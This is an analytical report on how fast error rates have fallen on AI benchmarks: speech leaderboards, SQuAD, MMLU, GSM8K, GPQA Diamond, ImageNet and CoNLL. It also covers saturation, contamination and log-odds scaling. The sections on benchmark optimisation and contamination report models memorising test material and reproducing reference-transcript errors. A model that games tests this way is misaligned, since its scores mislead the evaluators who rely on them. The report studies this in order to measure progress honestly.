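A prominent successor is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, launched in 2023. It covered 86 models by March 2026, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Its main English track averages WER over eight sets of recordings, which include audiobooks, TED talks, European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. Nearly all of these recordings are cut into clips of 30 seconds or less. A separate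 track uses longer recordings.

In March 2026, Transcribe, a model from the AI company Cohere, had the lowest average error rate on short clips, 5.42%. On long recordings, the voice software company ElevenLabs had the lowest average, 7.32%, and Transcribe averaged 9.73%. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that long recordings are harder partly because they contain more hesitations and repetitions, and partly because many models can only process a short stretch of audio at a time.

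The short-clip track also includes nine hours of recorded meetings from a collection called AMI. These are probably the track's closest match to Switchboard, because people in meetings talk to each other without a script. But they make up one eighth of the average, while audiobooks make up a quarter, so a model can get a good average without being especially good at conversation.

The leader has changed since March. In July, the press release *Modulate Earns #1 Spot on Hugging Face's Transcription Benchmark* (2026) announced a new one. In December, Cohere released Transcribe 2, with an average WER of 4.39%. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) ranks it first among models that anyone can download and third overall, behind two commercial services.

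### Why the new scores don't extend the old curve

The leaderboard's 4.39% in 2026 can't be compared directly with the 4.3% on Switchboard in 2021, because almost everything about the two measurements differs. The similar figures therefore don't show that speech recognition has stood still for five years. Much of the leaderboard's speech comes from people reading aloud or addressing an audience, which is usually easier to transcribe than a chat between friends. Some of it is harder than Switchboard in other ways, such as the range of accents and specialist vocabulary.

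The scoring rules and training data also differ. The leaderboard's software removes filler words such as "um" from both transcripts before it counts errors, whereas many of the errors on Switchboard involved hesitation sounds. Developers may train their models on any audio they can get, but IBM trained its Switchboard systems on a fairly fixed collection of telephone calls.

Even the leaderboard's own averages are hard to compare over time. Faisal gives the first Transcribe model's average as 6.26%, but the same model averaged 5.42% in March, presumably because the mix of recordings has changed. Comparing that March figure with the newer model's December figure would suggest that Cohere cut its error by 19%, when the like-for-like reduction was 30%.

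Hugging Face keeps adding recordings, and in November *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents. Other organizations run rankings with different recordings and very different results. StepAudio 3 ASR, a Chinese model, took first place on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in September with a WER of 1.7%, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026). This is a large improvement on its predecessor, which had 4.7% on the same index. But because the rankings use different recordings, these scores do not show that StepAudio 3 is more than twice as accurate as Transcribe 2.

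Developers may also tune their models to public tests. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird checked 11 publicly downloadable models for such tuning in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*. In one clip from the European Parliament, the speaker can be heard thanking the president at the start, but the reference transcript leaves out the words of thanks. Six models left them out too. When a generic synthetic voice spoke the same sentence, all 11 included them.

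Lebryk and colleagues then silenced numbers in audiobook clips. Some of the models with the best scores still wrote the missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. They did so less often on newly recorded audiobooks, which suggests that they recognized the old recordings and were not just guessing from context. In the parliamentary clips, the models with the lowest WER were also the most likely to repeat mistakes in the reference transcripts. These models' scores therefore overstate their accuracy on new speech, though the researchers do not calculate a corrected WER.

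One remedy is to keep some recordings secret. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 private sets, including about 19 hours of spontaneous conversation in American, British and Indian English. Appen, the company behind IBM's human transcripts, supplied some of the sets. Appen and the other supplier also sell training data to developers, so a model trained on similar recordings could have an advantage. Hugging Face therefore leaves the private sets out of the default average, but users can include them. The conversational recordings may become the closest equivalent to a new Switchboard, although there are no earlier results on them for comparison.

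The leaderboard has also begun to measure which words a model gets wrong. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes 300 clips of workplace speech containing 1,482 items, such as phone numbers and file paths, that a single wrong character can make useless. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and a model from Nvidia both had a WER of about 10% on these clips, but Whisper got about 13% of the items wrong and Nvidia's model 21%.

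## How far has error on language benchmarks fallen?

No leading language test spans 2012 to 2025. Researchers replaced each one a few years after its release, once systems did well on it, so the record is a series of short, steep falls on increasingly hard tests. On six of the best-known tests, error fell between threefold and about sixteenfold in three to five years. A much older test, in which systems pick out names in news articles, has a continuous record from 2003, and its error has only halved.

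| Test | Released | Items in the test set | Early error | Lowest error | Year of lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | about 9,500 | 49.0% | 4.3% | 2021 |
| GLUE | 2018 | about 425,000, in nine tasks | about 30% | about 9% | 2022 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | about 20,000, in eight tasks | about 29% | about 9% | 2022 |
| MMLU | 2020 | about 14,000 | 56% | about 7% | 2025 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 1,319 | 45% | about 3% | 2024 |
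| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 198 | 61.2% | 3.7% | 2026 |

The early error rates are for systems described in the papers that introduced the tests. For SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, "error" means 100 minus a score that can include partial credit, so it is not exactly the share of items a system gets wrong.

### Why each test lasted only a few years

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension with more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The answer to each question is a stretch of words in the accompanying passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapor that falls under gravity, and the right answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

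SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision (the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the system gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a system answers "under gravity", its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 on that question is 67%. Its exact match is zero.

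Rajpurkar and colleagues' first model had an F1 of 51.0% on SQuAD, compared with 86.8% for people. Five months later the best published model had reached 77.8%, according to *NewsQA* (2016), which gave this rapid progress as a reason for introducing a competing test. On Stanford's official leaderboard, systems passed the leaderboard's human scores of 82.3% for exact match in early 2018 and 91.2% for F1 that September. The best result, from LG AI Research in July 2021, is 90.6% exact match and 95.7% F1.

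The human scores are less reliable than they appear. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported 86.8%, the leaderboard later listed 91.2%, and the NewsQA team, using a different method, measured only 80.7%. People often choose a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the reference answer, whereas a system trained on tens of thousands of reference answers can learn where the annotators usually stopped.

In 2018 Stanford released SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage, so a system has to recognize them and decline to answer. The best of the adapted older systems that Stanford entered in May 2018 had an F1 of 66.3%, or an error of about 34%, when the leaders on SQuAD 1.1 had an F1 of about 90%. By March 2019 a system had passed the human F1 of 89.5%, and by June 2021 the best system had reached 93.2%, which put error below 7%.

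GLUE went through the same cycle in 2018 and 2019. It averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a Google transformer pretrained on a large body of text and then trained briefly on each task, raised scores sharply within months. Its successors passed the estimated human score in mid-2019. By then many of GLUE's developers had released SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks they chose partly because BERT did much worse on them than people did. Systems passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE in January 2021, about 20 months after its release.

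MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, was created to test models that had learned a great deal from general text without training for any one task. GPT-3 got 44% right in 2020, GPT-4 got 86% in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 got about 93% in 2025. Some of the remaining error comes from faulty questions. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. In 2021 OpenAI's best system, which used one model to propose solutions and another to pick the most promising, solved about 55% of them. By 2024 several models solved about 97%.

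Humanity's Last Exam, the successor to GPQA Diamond, has 2,500 expert-written questions. In OpenAI's comparison of models from 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 65.0%, with access to tools. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with a refined set of 1,000 questions.

Multiplying the falls on successive tests together would be a mistake, because the makers of a new test generally look for questions that current systems get wrong, which raises the starting error. A system with 4% error on SQuAD and a system with 35% error on Humanity's Last Exam are doing such different tasks that their error rates don't show which is more reliable.

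### The one long record

The longest well-known series of results comes from a contest that Erik Tjong Kim Sang and Fien De Meulder organized in 2003 for the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL). Systems must mark every name of a person, organization or place in Reuters news articles, plus a miscellaneous category that includes nationalities and events. The English test set contains about 5,600 names. A name counts as correct only if the system marks exactly the right words and assigns the right category. The score, F1, combines the share of the system's names that are correct with the share of the true names that it found.

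| Year | Best F1 on the English test | Shortfall from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| 2009 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2018 | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 2021 | 94.6% | 5.4% |

The winning system of 2003 combined four statistical classifiers. Later gains came mostly from neural networks first trained on large amounts of unlabeled text, as BERT was. Results since 2021 have stayed close to 94.6%. The best score barely changed between 2009 and 2012, so the shortfall has shrunk by a factor of about 1.7 since 2012. The error on every test in the first table shrank by a much larger factor.

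The decline was slow partly because the series began with error already down to 11%. The systems of 2003 could handle the many easy names, so later researchers had only the hard cases left. Mistakes in the reference labels also account for a good part of the remaining shortfall. The series is therefore a poor guide to how fast error falls from 50%, but it may be a better guide to how fast it falls once it is low.

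Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts running text, has an even longer history than the CoNLL scores and has also fallen steadily. The model gives a probability to each word before seeing it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. If those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, perplexity fell from about 125 for a neural network in 2012 to 20.5 for GPT-3 in 2020. The decline is steady because developers train language models to predict text, and every word contributes to the score. But perplexity isn't an error rate. Many words could reasonably follow "she opened the", so a model that gives "door" a probability of 30% has made no mistake. Halving perplexity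 also does not halve the number of wrong answers on any task, and nobody knows how low it could go, since some of what people write is unpredictable.

### GPQA Diamond from 2023 to 2026

GPQA Diamond has the steepest fall in error of the six tests. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. One example question in the prompt used by the testing firm Vals AI asks what a chemist most likely means by complaining that "my compounds are on top of each other". The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate a mixture by letting it travel up a coated plate, and substances of similar polarity travel about the same distance, so their spots overlap. A search engine isn't much help to someone who doesn't recognize the technique.

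| Model | Released | Error on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49.7% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 26.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 4.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 3.7% |

The rows from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking of 138 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 95.45%, or nine wrong answers out of 198. GPT-5.6 Sol is second at 95.20%, half a question behind. Half-question differences are possible because Vals AI uses two prompts, one with worked examples and one without. Vals AI has since archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

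At least one later model, GPT-6 Astra, has done slightly better. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports a score of 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.0%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index too, so newer models may never get comparable scores.

The differences between the top scores mean very little. If the 198 questions are a sample of the many that experts could have written, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is several times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 14 other models on Vals AI's list are within three points of the leader. The fall in error from 61% to about 4% is far too large to be noise.

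Much of the drop between GPT-4o and o3 came from models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Vals AI tested some models with this reasoning switched on and off. Grok 4 Fast's error fell from 37.9% without reasoning to 14.7% with it. Claude Opus 4.5's error fell less, from 20.5% to 14.1%. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher error with reasoning (23.5%) than without it (18.4%).

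Developers seem to have reported their scores on this test honestly, despite an obvious motive to inflate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran eight leading models itself and compared its results with the published ones. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest gaps were for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's, and Mistral Large, whose published score was 2.7 points lower. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

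The comparison with human experts is less reliable. Artificial Analysis gives scores of 65% for people with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, but these probably describe the larger pool of GPQA questions from which the 198 Diamond questions came. Models passed the 65% score in 2024. Expert validators had answered the Diamond questions correctly, so 65% would be a strangely low score for them. New experts would presumably do worse than the validators, but it is hard to say by how much.

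### What guessing does to the starting point

Since blind guessing on a four-option test gives an error of 75%, GPT-4's 61.2% on GPQA Diamond was much closer to ignorance than it sounds. Suppose that a system knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

An accuracy of 38.8% then means that *k* is about 18%. GPT-4 would have answered fewer than one question in five without guessing and gained the other 20 or so percentage points by luck. By the same calculation, GPT-3 answered about a quarter of the MMLU questions without guessing in 2020, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 answered practically none that way. Real systems can often rule out one or two options, so the line between answering and guessing is less sharp in practice, but the formula gives a sense of scale.

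Guessing also makes it misleading to compare starting error rates across tests. On SQuAD and GSM8K a system has to produce the answer, so one that knows nothing gets almost everything wrong. GSM8K's early error of 45% therefore reflects more knowledge of its subject than the same error would on MMLU.

Some models do worse than chance. Epoch AI explains that its scoring program looks for the answer in a fixed form, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter, so a correct answer phrased differently gets no points. Part of the early fall in error on such tests may come from models getting better at following formatting instructions, which has little to do with knowledge of subjects such as physics or law.

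### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest that anyone can expect on the test. If the scores are that close but could still rise, they call the test stagnated, and a new training method may separate the top models again. Their definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, because models can still differ measurably well above the human level.

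To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best and fifth-best scores on a test and divide the gap between them by the noise that one would expect in that gap. They call the result *R*, and convert it to an index between 0 and 1:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and near 0 when their scores are widely spread. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The gap was 1.0 point and the estimated noise was 3.4 points, so *R* was 0.30 and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the noise was 9.3 points, so the index was 0.22.

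Akhtar and colleagues applied this index to 60 text-based tests and found that 29 (48%) were highly saturated, which they defined as an index of at least 0.7.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To keep a few very large tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, which treats Math-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, the usual formula gives noise of about 0.7 points and an index of only 0.14. When they used the full number of items for every test, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking of the tests barely changed, however, so the study is more reliable on which tests are more saturated than on how many are saturated.

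The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. In the study's data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. With 198 questions, the formula gives an index of about 0.88, which is in the "high" range. But the best error then fell from 12.3% to 3.7% in about a year. Scores had at most stagnated, and anyone who retired the test then would have missed this improvement. Calling the test saturated was much more accurate by May 2026, when Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as "clearly saturated".

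The study also examined how 14 properties of the tests relate to saturation. Age and size had the most consistent effects. Of the tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is modest and not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more items reduce the estimated noise and so increase *R*.

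Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced tests of similar age. Several other features thought to slow saturation made no clear difference. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as those with free-form answers. Tests in several languages appeared more resistant, mostly because they were 16 months younger on average. Tests with secret questions did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four secret tests, too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

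### Have the models seen the questions?

Error can also fall because a model has learned the test itself. Most language tests are public, and developers train models on web text that may include the questions, the answers or close copies of both, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers try to filter out known test questions, but paraphrases and translations are hard to catch.

Contamination happens. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Much of this exposure came from researchers typing test questions into ChatGPT when OpenAI could use such conversations for training. Exposure doesn't prove that the models learned the answers, but a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues suggests that they memorized some of the material. When the researchers hid one wrong option in MMLU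 questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it, the model produced the exact missing text 57% of the time. Knowing the subject doesn't help much with reproducing a particular wrong option.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from testing models on newly written questions. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote about 1,200 arithmetic problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty and that no model could have seen. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the models that most readily reproduced the original GSM8K text tended to drop more. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

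An 8-point contamination effect would explain less than a fifth of the fall in error on GSM8K, from 45% to about 3%. But a model with a measured error of 3% and a true error of 11% would have improved about fourfold since 2021, rather than fifteenfold. This is a worst case, because the models with the largest drops were not the ones that set the records. Still, contamination could most easily produce the last part of each curve, where error falls from about 10% to about 3%.

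Epoch AI mentions in its newsletter a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, years after the answer went online. It works as a trick question, and people get it wrong too. This is a small piece of evidence against wholesale memorization, because a model that recited the answers to GSM8K would get it right.

Nobody seems to have done the equivalent of Scale AI's experiment for GPQA Diamond, whose questions have been available online since 2023. Epoch's scores agree with the developers' own, but this doesn't rule out contamination, because Epoch used the same 198 questions and a model that had memorized them would do equally well in both evaluations. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since the same models also went from failing to succeeding at research problems with no published answer, but it could account for a few of the last points gained.

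Prior exposure to test material is still a problem in newer kinds of test. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have been exposed to those vulnerabilities before. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities discovered between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so these drops are an upper limit on the effect of exposure.

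Testing firms have responded by keeping more questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of this secret material in its index to 40% in September 2026, explicitly to prevent gaming, and raised it to 60% in October. Secrecy won't stop these tests from saturating if models keep improving, but it removes one way their error could fall without any improvement in the models.

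## How many orders of magnitude per decade do the records show?

On tests with records of nine years or more, the lowest error rate has fallen by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 orders of magnitude per decade, except under ImageNet's lenient top-5 scoring, where it fell by 1.4. On language tests that lasted three to five years, the rates range from 1.3 to 4.1. Much of this spread comes from how people score, choose and retire tests.

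The last column of the table divides each fall by the number of calendar years it took and scales the result to ten.

| Record | Period | Error | Orders of magnitude | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-5, contest winners | 2012–2017 | 16.4% → 2.25% | 0.86 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet top-5, single networks | 2012–2021 | 18.2% → 0.98% | 1.27 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet top-1, any training data | 2012–2022 | 40.7% → 9.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
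| ImageNet top-1, ImageNet data only | 2012–2021 | 40.7% → 12.2% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Switchboard | 1995–2021 | 43% → 4.3% | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Switchboard | 2012–2021 | about 14% → 4.3% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| CallHome | 2015–2021 | 14.1% → 6.8% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| CoNLL names | 2003–2021 | 11.2% → 5.4% | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016–2021 | 49.0% → 4.3% | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018–2021 | 33.7% → 6.8% | 0.70 | 2.3 |
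| GLUE | 2018–2022 | 30% → 9% | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| SuperGLUE | 2019–2022 | 29% → 9% | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 2020–2025 | 56% → 7% | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 2021–2024 | 45% → 3% | 1.18 | 3.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023–2026 | 61.2% → 3.7% | 1.22 | 4.1 |

Starting the first row from the 15.3% of AlexNet's other entry, which used extra data, still gives a rate of 1.7.

### Top-5 error falls about twice as fast as top-1

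The second row of the table ends with a Microsoft model from 2021. *Florence* (2021) reports that the model reached 90.05% top-1 and 99.02% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Its top-1 error was 4 times lower than that of a single AlexNet, and its top-5 error was almost 19 times lower. The same two systems therefore give a rate of 0.68 orders of magnitude per decade for top-1 error and 1.4 for top-5 error.

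The factor of two extends beyond these two networks. For several well-known systems, top-5 error is close to the square of top-1 error, and squaring a number doubles its distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale.

| System | Top-1 error | Top-1 error squared | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40.7% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| AmoebaNet-C | 16.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| BiT-L, a large Google ResNet | 12.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
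| Florence | 9.95% | 0.99% | 0.98% |

This is only a rough regularity, but it means that anyone who quotes the top-5 record will report about twice as much progress as someone who quotes top-1. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls the winning top-5 error a fair proxy for the field's progress. That error fell by 1.6 orders of magnitude per decade from 2010 to 2017. Top-1 error never sustained that pace.

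The rate also depends, though less, on how researchers prepare a model for the test. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports three top-1 errors for its model: 13.7% when the model had only the class names, 9.4% when the researchers trained a small classifier on top of it, and 9.0% when they trained the whole image network further on ImageNet. Measured from AlexNet, these errors give rates of 0.47, 0.64 and 0.66 orders of magnitude per decade. The last is the fairest comparison, since AlexNet also learned from ImageNet's labels.

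### Start and end dates

Switchboard's long-run rate of 0.38 hides two fast periods and two slow ones.

| Period | Word error rate | Orders of magnitude per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% → 19.3% | 0.70 |
| 2000–2012 | 19.3% → about 14% | 0.12 |
| 2012–2017 | about 14% → 5.1% | 0.88 |
| 2017–2021 | 5.1% → 4.3% | 0.19 |

A forecaster in 2012 who extrapolated from the trend since 2000 would have expected error to fall by about a quarter over the next decade, but it fell by more than two thirds in nine years. A forecaster in 2017 who extrapolated from the previous five years would have expected error to fall faster than it did.

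The starting figure for Switchboard is also uncertain. *Reducing word error rate on conversational speech from the Switchboard corpus* (Jeanrenaud, Eide and colleagues, 1995) puts earlier word error rates at around 70%. *Learning string edit distance* gives a figure above 45% for the summer of 1996, a year after the 43% in the table. Starting from 70% in 1994 raises the long-run rate to 0.45 orders of magnitude per decade, and starting from 45% in 1996 gives 0.41. Even a large disagreement about the first measurement changes the rate little because the rate is averaged over a quarter of a century.

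Rates from short records are less certain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but GPQA Diamond only appeared that November. Counting from November 2023 to February 2026, when the best error was 4.5%, gives a rate of 5.0 orders of magnitude per decade instead of 4.1. Because the test is small, GPT-6 Astra's true error could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%, and this alone allows any rate from about 3 to 5.

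The rate for ImageNet top-1 error depends on which result counts as the current record. If it is still BASIC-L's 8.9% from 2023, the rate since 2022 is almost zero, and the rate since 2012 drops from 0.66 to 0.47. But two papers report lower errors for networks that learn from images, video, sound and text together. *OmniVec* (2023) reports 7.6% and lists BASIC-L as the previous best. *OmniVec2* (2025) reports 6.4%, which would mean a rate of about 0.5 since 2022 and 0.62 since 2012.

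The second paper also gives an ImageNet accuracy of 89.3%. The two figures may come from different training setups, but the discrepancy is a reason not to base a trend on the higher one. With either figure, the long-run decline in top-1 error is between about 0.5 and 0.7 orders of magnitude per decade.

### Why short-lived tests look so fast

Most of the language tests were designed to start with high error, and researchers lost interest in them once only a few percent remained. A test whose error falls from 50% to 4% covers 1.1 orders of magnitude, whatever it measures. That is a rate of 2.2 per decade if the test lasts five years and 5.5 if it lasts two. SQuAD 1.1, MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond all follow this pattern fairly closely, so their rates mostly reflect how long each test lasted.

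A benchmark's fastest progress can last only a few months. In SQuAD's first five months, error fell from 49.0% to 22.2%, a pace of about 8 orders of magnitude per decade, but the average over five years was 2.1.

Joining short records together seriously overstates how fast error fell. SQuAD 1.1 from 2016 to 2021, GSM8K from 2021 to 2024, and GPQA Diamond from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026 form a ten-year chain. Multiplying the three falls gives a factor of about 2,300, or 3.4 orders of magnitude in a decade, but no test in the table had a fall close to that size. The chain leaves out every increase in error when researchers moved to a harder test, and it includes only the years in which each test was easiest to improve on.

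MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a model's accuracy typically drops by 16% to 33% when it moves from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. The same model could easily have 10% error on MMLU and 30% on MMLU-Pro.

Long-lived tests have the opposite bias. Researchers kept using Switchboard for two decades partly because it stayed difficult. They would have stopped using a test that systems mastered quickly, so it would not have a long record. The long records also include flat years at the end, when faulty labels or a lack of interest may have hidden real improvement. These records probably understate how fast systems improved at the underlying tasks, though by how much is hard to say.

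Fewer than half of the benchmark records in one large study improved steadily. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, only 51% of which had results from three or more dates. It then sorted 1,079 record curves by shape, each with at least five results over at least a year. About 43% resembled continuous growth, 35% rose early and then flattened, and 22% stayed flat before a sudden jump. The paper's example of continuous growth was ImageNet, whose smooth curve makes it a rather unusual benchmark.

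### Log error or log-odds?

A constant number of orders of magnitude per decade means error shrinks by the same percentage every year. The main alternative is that the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds, rises at a constant rate. The odds are accuracy divided by error, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. Under this alternative, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

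The two measures differ by a single term:

change in log-odds = log₁₀(starting error ÷ final error) + log₁₀(final accuracy ÷ starting accuracy)

Once accuracy reaches 90%, it can rise by at most 11% in relative terms, so the second term cannot exceed 0.05. When accuracy starts low, it can grow several-fold, and the second term may be larger than the first.

| Fall in error | Orders of magnitude in error | Orders of magnitude in odds |
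|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 50% → 10% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 10% → 1% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 1% → 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OSWorld, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, shows how differently error rates and odds of success measure progress when error is high. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on it rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. Error fell by only 0.4 orders of magnitude, but the odds of success rose by 1.2. The error figure makes the change from a useless system to a fairly useful one look minor.

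Among the records in the main table, using log-odds changes the rate of improvement most on the language exams. MMLU's rate rises from 1.8 to 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, while ImageNet's top-1 rate rises from 0.66 to 0.84. The CoNLL rate barely changes, from 0.18 to 0.19, because error on that test was low from the start. Log-odds are not meaningful for Switchboard because word error rate can exceed 100%.

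Correcting for guessing on a four-option exam doesn't change the ratio of two error rates, but it does change the odds. If only the questions a system could answer without luck counted as correct, MMLU's log-odds rate would be 2.9.

Neither log error nor log-odds gives a straight line for every record. In log error, the decline in ImageNet's top-1 error slowed from 0.74 orders of magnitude per decade in 2012–2017 to 0.57 in 2017–2022. In log-odds, it slowed from 1.03 to 0.65. Progress on MMLU also slowed less in log error, but the GPQA Diamond record from May 2024 to February 2026 was closer to a straight line in log-odds.

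The choice between log error and log-odds affects forecasts even at low error rates, where the two scales nearly agree, because the fitted slope also reflects earlier years of high error. Extending MMLU's 2020–2025 trend by ten years gives an error of about 0.11% with log error and 0.03% with log-odds. Neither figure is a realistic prediction, because some of the test's questions are known to be faulty. Forecasts that start below 10% error are safer if they use only the data below 10%, where the two scales give almost the same slope.

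### Earlier attempts to track the trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, asked whether AlexNet was a sudden break from earlier progress in image recognition. The group argues that raw error is a poor scale for this because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore also measures the jump in the logarithm of the error rate and in the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of images per mistake.

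The best error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points in one year. That is nearly four years of progress at the earlier pace, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. By the same calculation, it was four years early on the log scale and six on the reciprocal scale. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years on any of the three scales. However, the earlier pace comes from just two contests, so all three estimates are loose.

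In its comparison with human performance, AI Impacts described progress on ImageNet as slower after 2015. The contest results support this, since the winners' top-5 error fell at a rate of 2.2 orders of magnitude per decade from 2012 to 2015 and 1.0 from 2015 to 2017.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, tried to cover the whole field in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a public notebook that merged several existing collections of results on vision, speech, games and language. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon need legal, political or technical attention.

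The project mainly gathered data and did not calculate a general rate of progress. It did assess individual problems, describing reading comprehension as generally unsolved but promising and writing programs from descriptions as very much unsolved. It stopped after 2017, before most of the fall in error on language tests.

Stanford's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that the best ImageNet systems went from four top-1 errors in ten tries in December 2012 to one in ten. It puts top-5 accuracy at about 85% in 2013 and almost 99% in 2020. The report presents both measures as accuracy, but they imply that error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude per decade for top-1 and 1.6 for top-5, in line with the table above.

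The 2026 edition charts scores as a percentage of human performance and concludes that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate within months. This scale shows when machines pass people, but it makes later reductions in error hard to see. If people get 94.9% right on ImageNet's top-5 measure, a system with 2.25% error scores 103% and a system with 0.1% error scores 105%, so a 22-fold reduction in mistakes would hardly show on the chart.

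### A range for long-lived tests

Only three of the tests have records of nine years or more, so any general claim rests on little evidence. Since 2012, error has fallen by 0.25 orders of magnitude per decade on CoNLL, 0.57 on Switchboard and about 0.5 to 0.7 on ImageNet's top-1 measure. Including earlier years lowers the rate to 0.18 for CoNLL and 0.38 for Switchboard. ImageNet's top-5 measure, which allows five guesses per image, is the only long record with a rate above 1, at 1.4.

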